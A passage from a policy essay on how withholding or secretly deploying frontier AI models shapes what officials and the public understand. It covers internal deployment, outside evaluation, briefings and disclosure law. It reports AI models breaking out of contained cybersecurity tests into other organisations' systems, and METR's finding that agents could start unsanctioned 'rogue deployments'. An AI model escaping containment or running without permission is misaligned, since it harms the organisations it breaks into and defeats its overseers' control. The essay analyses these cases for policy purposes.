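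Forrest notes that the benchmarks may be classified. If they are, officials will learn earlier what new models can do, but the public may not find out why a model counted as dangerous. The policy would then shrink the perception overhang in government but not elsewhere.

The memorandum of 5 June, however, made it official policy to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". A demonstration of a powerful weapon can frighten officials and also make them want one. Anthropic had warned them about an ability but couldn't control what they concluded from it.

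Fable 5 was Anthropic's attempt to give the public some of Mythos's abilities safely. If a user's request looked dangerous, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answered instead. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export control rules to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the models. Anthropic could not easily tell which customers were foreign, so it suspended access for everyone. Forrest mentions news reports that the government and a company using the models had found a way around some of the safeguards.

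A flaw in the safeguards would have been a reason to act even without the April warning. But officials had already spent two months treating this family of models as a threat to banks and infrastructure, which probably made them quicker to intervene. The directive is some evidence that alarmed governments make worse policy, because it was aimed at foreigners but also took the product away from Americans. The voluntary review, which the same administration issued within two weeks of the directive, is evidence against that claim.

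The models were still suspended at the end of June. By 6 October Anthropic was offering a later version, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for access, so the restrictions had not ended its work on the Mythos family.

OpenAI also limited a release. The details are third-hand, since the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* quotes an article in The Verge about a report in The Information. According to that report, Sam Altman told employees that, at the federal government's request, OpenAI would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of business customers, and that the administration would approve each one individually.

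The post also raises a worry that has little to do with hacking, which is that a government that decides who may use a model, and when, could press the company to change how the model describes politics, race or migration. The post offers no evidence that this happened with GPT-5.6. Still, the danger is a drawback of withholding a model, because thousands of users can test a public model for political bias, while a handful of approved customers have less reason to complain.

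### Why officials believed Anthropic

A defender of release could reply that the warning worked only because officials had seen what public versions of Claude could do, and so could easily imagine a stronger one. This argument has some merit. Anthropic had already reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had used an earlier version of Claude in attacks on around 30 organisations. A warning that a much better hacking model existed would have sounded far less plausible in 2019.

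This makes past releases useful background for a warning, but it doesn't show that the newest model has to be public. A company could release its models a generation late and still have a record that people can judge. Anthropic did something close to this in April when it released Claude Opus 4.7, which is less capable than Mythos, with new safeguards that it wanted to test before releasing a model like Mythos.

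Another reply is that outsiders could check Anthropic's claims. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, promised a "rigorous, independent approach" in a statement quoted by ASIS International. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also tested the model. Anthropic reported in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. On 2 June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the project.

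Most of these results came after the bankers' meeting, so they can't explain it. But government organisations had tested the model themselves by then, so officials were not simply taking Anthropic's word for it. They had little reason to, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and was fighting it in court that same week. Access for independent experts seems to have mattered more than trust in the company. By contrast, OpenAI showed journalists the full GPT-2 model before outside researchers could assess it.

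### Is "too dangerous to release" marketing?

Some people were immediately suspicious, as in 2019. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said on a podcast that Anthropic was good at "scaring people" when it launched products. Gizmodo noted that the Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Chris Olah had all been at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. The blog post on GPT-5.6 calls the government's restrictions a coup for the industry, because customers will pay more for a product that was once forbidden.

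Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, thought withholding Mythos was quite different from withholding GPT-2. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution because it didn't know what effect easily generated text would have. Releasing Mythos, he wrote, would have given anyone with a credit card ways to attack nearly all the world's software. His comparison is fair to both companies. OpenAI's warning was vague, and it has held up less well than the one about Mythos.

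Even a specific warning can be exaggerated. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Suppose also that the company would warn of danger 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 45% of the time if it weren't, because danger attracts publicity. After a warning, the official should raise her estimate only to 33%. Now suppose independent testers would report serious danger 80% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. If they also report danger, her estimate should rise from 33% to 80%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a company with mixed motives can still give a useful warning, as long as someone else can test the model.

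Withholding a model also costs money. A company that wants only publicity can call its model frightening and sell it the same day, so a warning is more believable from a company that gives up sales than from one that is launching the model. The difference is smaller if the company expects to recover the sales later at a higher price. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 two months after its warning, but it couldn't have known in April how that would turn out.

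Anthropic most likely meant the warning and also benefited from it. Doubts about its sincerity matter mainly for the public, because a skeptical bank can run Mythos on its own software, while an ordinary person has to choose between believing the company and believing its critics. Axios wrote in September that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

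### What citizens learnt

No pollster appears to have asked people whether they had heard of Mythos, so the nearest evidence is about the company. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports that 50% of 2,000 adults surveyed two weeks after the announcement were unfamiliar with Anthropic's chief executive. In June, Verasight found that 51% had heard of Claude and 90% of ChatGPT. Among people who knew at least one AI tool, only 9% had used Claude in the past 30 days.

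A person can read about a dangerous new AI without remembering who made it, so these figures don't prove that most people missed the news. They do suggest that few Americans had used any version of Claude recently enough to imagine a better one. Pew Research Center's latest figures on how much people have heard about AI are from February, which is too early to cover this news.

Voters did favour the kind of policy that the warning led to. ARI, an advocacy group, surveyed 750 Republican voters in May for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), and 77% supported federal tests of advanced AI for national security risks before public release. Later that month, Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

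AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, is more informative because respondents had to choose between two policies. Of these respondents, 65% wanted the government to require a safety review before release, and 22% preferred a voluntary review like the one in the executive order. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported required review. However, AIPI campaigns for AI regulation, and one of its questions described an executive order on reviews as still under consideration, eight days after the White House had issued one.

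None of these polls can show that Mythos changed anyone's mind, because the pollsters didn't ask the same questions before April. Worry about AI had been widespread since 2023, so it seems more likely that voters already wanted stricter rules and that the announcement gave officials a reason to move towards them. If so, the perception overhang that held policy back was in government, and a warning that reached mainly officials and bankers was enough to start reducing it.

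A company's warning would not be enough for some decisions. People need some idea of what AI can do to choose a career, protect their savings from fraud or judge whether a politician's plan makes sense. A closed meeting at the Treasury did not help them with this, and a 240-page technical document helped only a little.

### Accidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's, during cybersecurity tests that should have been contained. People learnt what the models could do because the tests went wrong, not through a product release or a planned announcement.

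Accidents like these are close to the warning shots that Scott Alexander hoped would come early. They are harder to dismiss as marketing than a system card, since the company has to admit that its controls failed. They also show what a model does in circumstances nobody chose for a demonstration. But they have victims and happen unpredictably, and outsiders depend on the company or the victim to report and explain them.

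The incidents may also have made people more willing to listen. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios counted 142 million views on X alone within about a day and a half. Democrats in Congress called for regulation, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

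Coxon had no new model to show. Amodei and others had given similar warnings for years, and Axios attributed the different response this time to tone and timing, noting that the attack on Hugging Face had already rattled Washington. Mythos, the suspension of Fable 5 and the spring's emergency meetings also preceded Coxon's warning, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But members of Congress responded within two days to a claim they had heard many times, after recent events had made it easier to believe.

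## What if companies keep their best models secret?

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview but announced it publicly. Advocates of release have more reason to fear a company that builds a better model and uses it for its own work without telling anyone, because outsiders then can't use the model and get no warning about it. A company's use of a model for its own work, which researchers call internal deployment, can go on for months before the model is released, if it is released at all.

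It helps to split the perception overhang, actual capability C minus believed capability B, into two parts. If P is the capability of the best public system, then

C − B = (C − P) + (P − B)

C − P is hidden progress, which outsiders can't see for themselves. P − B is what they could learn from public models but haven't. Suppose C is 20, P is 14 and B is 5. The overhang is 15, of which 6 is hidden. If the company releases its best model, P rises to 20 and nothing is hidden, but the overhang stays at 15 until people learn from the release. Secrecy matters most for people who keep up with public models, such as specialist officials and academics, because most of their overhang is hidden.

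### How far ahead are internal models?

| Model | When the company had it | What outsiders heard | When the public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022 | Rumours | March 2023, about 7 months later |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | In some form by November 2023 | Rumours about a project called Q* | September 2024, about 10 months later |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | July 2025 or earlier | Its score, which OpenAI announced | Not "for many months", Altman said |
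| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use from 24 February 2026 | Test results on 7 April | Still not available in late June |

These intervals don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI kept testing and improving GPT-4 after August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and says it spent six months making the model safer. Much of the seven months therefore went into preparing GPT-4 for release. The date for o1 comes from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck for the AI safety group Redwood Research. Whatever OpenAI had in November 2023 was presumably weaker than the model it released ten months later.

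OpenAI withheld its olympiad model but did not keep it secret. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reported that the model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. The Hans India's *OpenAI's Experimental AI Matches Gold Medal Math Olympiad Performance, GPT-5 Launch Soon* includes Altman's remark about the delay. GPT-5 came out the following month. Journalists who then asked whether AI had hit a wall were judging a product weaker at mathematics than OpenAI's best model, as OpenAI had already told them. The brief announcement evidently did little to change how they interpreted the next launch.

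In 2026, AI companies have continued to use models internally before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that Anthropic appears to have done this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and OpenAI with GPT-5.5.

Estimates of the usual lead are guesses by well-informed people. Buck guessed that a crystal ball would have to see 2.5 months into the future to be as useful to him as a job at a leading AI company. That was close to the median view of the company staff he had asked, but he wasn't confident in it and wanted a proper survey. He was counting everything relevant to AI safety, and thought insiders' knowledge of safety methods mattered more than their early view of new models. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones.

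How far a secret model is ahead of public ones depends on its lead in months and on how fast AI is improving. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, August 2025) cited METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a model 2.5 months ahead can handle tasks 28% longer, and one six months ahead can handle tasks 81% longer. If the doubling time were four months, a model six months ahead could handle tasks 2.8 times as long.

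The gap could become much larger if AI starts to do most AI research, as in Toby Ord's warning about hidden progress. *Model access for third-parties* borrows a forecast in which the newest internal model makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while a model three months older makes it about twice as fast. By February 2029 the figures are 84 times and 9 times. These numbers are very speculative and, according to the post, probably overstate the disadvantage for outsiders, who mostly do other kinds of work. But with any accelerating technology, a three-month delay hides more progress each year.

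Buck expects the lead to shrink before it grows. Competition currently pushes companies to release models soon after testing them, but a company far ahead would feel less of that pressure.

Total secrecy would be hard to keep up. In July 2025, according to Delaney and Acharya, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Company staff also gossip, and Buck hears a good deal of it. Specialists will often know that an unreleased model exists. Most people don't hear the rumours, and those who do can't easily tell reliable ones from unreliable ones, such as the claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters.

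### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, mostly at leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who addressed the question clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public deployment. The other six gave more complicated answers, and three of them thought it would vary by company.

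Interviewees most often expected secrecy because a company would not want to speed up its competitors, a reason given in 12 interviews. In 10 interviews, people mentioned computing power, since chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. A PhD student expected companies to keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones trained on the larger models' output. In that case the public would get a steady series of new products and might not realise that companies were withholding larger models.

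Money was also the most common reason for expecting release. A start-up founder pointed out that AI companies have to raise about another $20 billion every year, and need growing revenue to do it. The possibility that governments would stop companies from keeping such models to themselves came up in seven interviews. The US government did intervene in 2026, but it restricted Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which widened the gap.

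The sample is small and not very representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The team used Claude to sort the answers into categories. Their abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting advanced coding or research systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" by companies or governments. This figure may be higher because it describes a trend and includes governments. Many of the participants think companies could realistically keep their best models secret. Almost all favoured more transparency as a remedy, though they disagreed about whether governments should set firm limits.

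### What companies could publish

Companies normally describe a new model in a system card, a document that sets out its test results and safeguards. Most system cards are published when the model is released, so the public can't read them while the model is still secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that it is unclear whether companies test their internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they release. If they don't, even their own staff may underestimate a model.

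A company could instead report on its internal models regularly. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list of questions for it to answer, including:

- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, especially where there has been a sudden jump in an area such as hacking
- how internal models score on a few public tests of programming and AI research, reported after each major update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner
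- what share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to internal ones
- how long the models work without a human steering them.

An honest answer to the opening question would give C − P directly. How a company splits its computing between customers and its own research is a useful check on that answer, because a company that moves chips from customers to research probably has a model worth using there.

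Such reports could also do harm. A rival that learns of a big shift towards internal use may rush to do the same, and details of safeguards could help someone evade them. Charnock and colleagues would therefore limit public reports to general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. This protects the company but leaves out much of what would inform the public. A company that reports using AI for "coding assistance" could mean a model that completes lines of code or one that writes whole programs.

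### Outside evaluators

Few people will take a company's word for its own model, so the best substitute for trying the model is a report from an outsider who has. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the non-profit METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

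METR's assessment nearly solves the problem of secret models, because it covers a company's best models at a given time, whether or not the company plans to release them. But the process is slow. METR studied the companies from 16 February to 16 March and published on 19 May, though it expected the danger to increase substantially within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

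METR also acknowledged that it depended on the companies. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the project without the public finding out. Companies could also redact that information, and METR disclosed redactions only where it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to and free use of their models.

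Evaluators may also be reluctant to say what they haven't seen. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee said the organisation had not stated publicly what access it had beyond the models it had already reported on. Another participant thought companies would be less willing to grant special access if other groups then asked for it too. Readers could therefore wrongly take an evaluator's silence as reassurance.

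Government institutes have more leverage and can brief ministers directly. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes non-public versions of their safeguards, and that the institutes found weaknesses, which the companies then fixed. The American institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and Delaney and Acharya want it to start earlier in their development. Officials would then get its findings sooner, but the public would learn only what the government chose to publish.

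### Briefing officials

Confidential briefings work only if officials pay attention to a technology they can't try. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested something close to this. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. They randomly sent each office a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank. One story described the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

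Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff concluded that the two worked equally well. These increases are relative, so if 10 offices in 100 had responded to the background email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Stressing ethics rather than competition in the email made no difference.

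Legislative offices in states without AI laws were more likely to engage, which is encouraging for anyone trying to reach people who know little about AI. But legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) points out that the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most.

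The experiment suggests that someone briefing officials about a hidden model should describe a concrete incident as well as test scores. It doesn't show that officials would believe the briefing, because clicks measure interest rather than belief. Legislators could also look up the subjects of the emails, which they couldn't do with a secret model. A misleading story might attract as many clicks as a true one, which is a good reason to have an independent expert at the briefing.

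Who tells the story may matter too. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials of emails to legislators about substance use. In the first two, legislators were significantly more likely to open a fact sheet when the sender included a personal story. So legislators may pay more attention to an engineer who has worked with an internal model than to a think tank that has read about it.

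Briefings can influence more people than attend them. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center about an experiment in a Southern state legislature, in which he briefed about 75 legislators in person on real bills. Lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so briefing a few legislators can change how others vote. Confidentiality weakens this effect. A legislator who may not repeat what she heard can still use it to decide her own vote, but she can't explain that vote to colleagues or find out whether they have heard the same thing.

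### Demonstrations

The American group CivAI builds interactive demonstrations that show policymakers how AI can produce deepfakes and phishing messages, fraudulent emails that trick people into giving away passwords. Officials don't need to understand benchmarks to follow a demonstration in which a computer imitates their own voice.

However, CivAI can only demonstrate models it has access to, so its work reduces P − B, which may be the larger part of the gap for most legislators, but not C − P. Only the company, or someone it gives access to, can demonstrate a secret model, and the company will choose tasks that suit its purpose. It would be fairer to let officials bring their own tasks and watch an independent evaluator run them. These sessions would have to be repeated for each new generation of models, and they take too much time to reach more than a small part of the public.

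### What the law requires

For secret models, all of the methods so far depend on the company's consent. A company that wants to hide a model will reveal it only if the law requires it to. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main laws as they stood in January 2026.

| Law | Main duties that cover internal models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential summaries every quarter of catastrophic risks from internal use; reports of safety incidents within 15 days | In force |
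| New York's RAISE Act | Similar quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of large developers | Signed in December 2025, takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general framework for managing risk throughout a model's life; reports of serious incidents; detailed reports on models placed on the market | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |

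Both American laws require a company to publish a report on a new frontier model before releasing it, but not if the company only uses the model internally. Companies send the quarterly summaries to state officials in confidence. A company could therefore obey both laws for years without the public learning that its best model exists.

Officials may not learn much either. The companies submit summaries instead of the underlying test results, and neither state has an independent way to check the summaries. Both laws also require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines that term. California protects employees who report serious risks, so officials there could also learn from employees willing to come forward.

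Quarterly reports are also slow compared with the lead they are meant to reveal. Even if a company files on time, the latest report is on average a month and a half old, and almost three months old just before the next one. If insiders are only 2.5 months ahead, a company could train a model, use it and release it between two reports. The reports would be far more useful if the lead grew to six months or a year.

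Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers most general-purpose models that a company uses internally in the EU, because it treats a model as being on the market once the company builds it into a system for its own use, but this reading is untested. For models that stay internal, they expect regulators to receive mainly the general framework and not the detailed reports. Much of the internal use that matters also takes place outside the EU, in California.

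AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post that calls its conclusions tentative, warns that such laws could widen the gap. If a law adds work before a release but not before internal use, companies have another reason to delay the release. This seems a minor problem if companies only have to publish a report, since the leading ones already write system cards. It is more serious if they need government approval. That requirement kept Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 from the public in June 2026, while their makers could, as far as anyone knows, go on developing them.

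### How these methods compare with release

| Method | Whom it reaches | Who vouches for it | How quickly it dates | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Specialists and journalists | The company | When the next model is ready | Rivals and attackers learn what is possible |
| Outside evaluation | Specialists and officials | An evaluator that needs the company's cooperation | Within months | Softened or missing criticism |
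| Confidential briefing | A few officials | The company or government experts | Within months | Decisions that the public can't check |
| Demonstration | Whoever attends or tries it | Whoever built it | When better public models appear | Exaggeration |
| Legal report | State officials | The company | Within three months | False reassurance |
| Release | Anyone who tries the product | The users | When a better internal model exists | Misuse and faster research by rivals |

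Among officials and specialists, a good outside evaluation narrows C − P nearly as much as release does. It may do more in some areas, because evaluators test for abilities that ordinary users would never notice. Release has an advantage where nobody knows what to test for, since millions of users will try things that a small team wouldn't think of. Release also lets journalists and academics check the company's claims without asking permission.

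Releasing a model gives the general public a chance to learn about progress that was hidden, but many people didn't learn about it after GPT-5 came out. A demonstration that reaches a large audience might teach them more than another update to an app they use for emails. Still, a popular product can create common knowledge, which none of the confidential methods can do.

AI Futures Notes argues that giving access only to selected researchers, policymakers and businesses loses most of the benefits of public release, including broad awareness. Its main concern is a company that uses a secret model to automate AI research, because by the time the public sees the resulting system, its makers may have lost control of it or gained too much power. The post concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also says the biggest drawback of release may be that it speeds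 up AI research at other companies.

Its preferred policy, at least for models that can do nearly all of a company's AI research, is for the company to release them before using them for that research. This would keep C − P close to zero. But the company would be giving away the advantage that came up in 12 of Field and colleagues' interviews, so few would do it voluntarily. It would also make the model available to everyone when outsiders understood it least, which is unacceptable if the model could help an amateur cause mass casualties.

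A less risky rule would require a company to let an independent evaluator test such a model, and publish the main results, before it could use the model extensively for research. Rivals would learn roughly how far ahead the company was, but attackers would get no new tool. Lawmakers would have to define "extensively", which California and New York have not done, and give the evaluator a legal right of access to the model.
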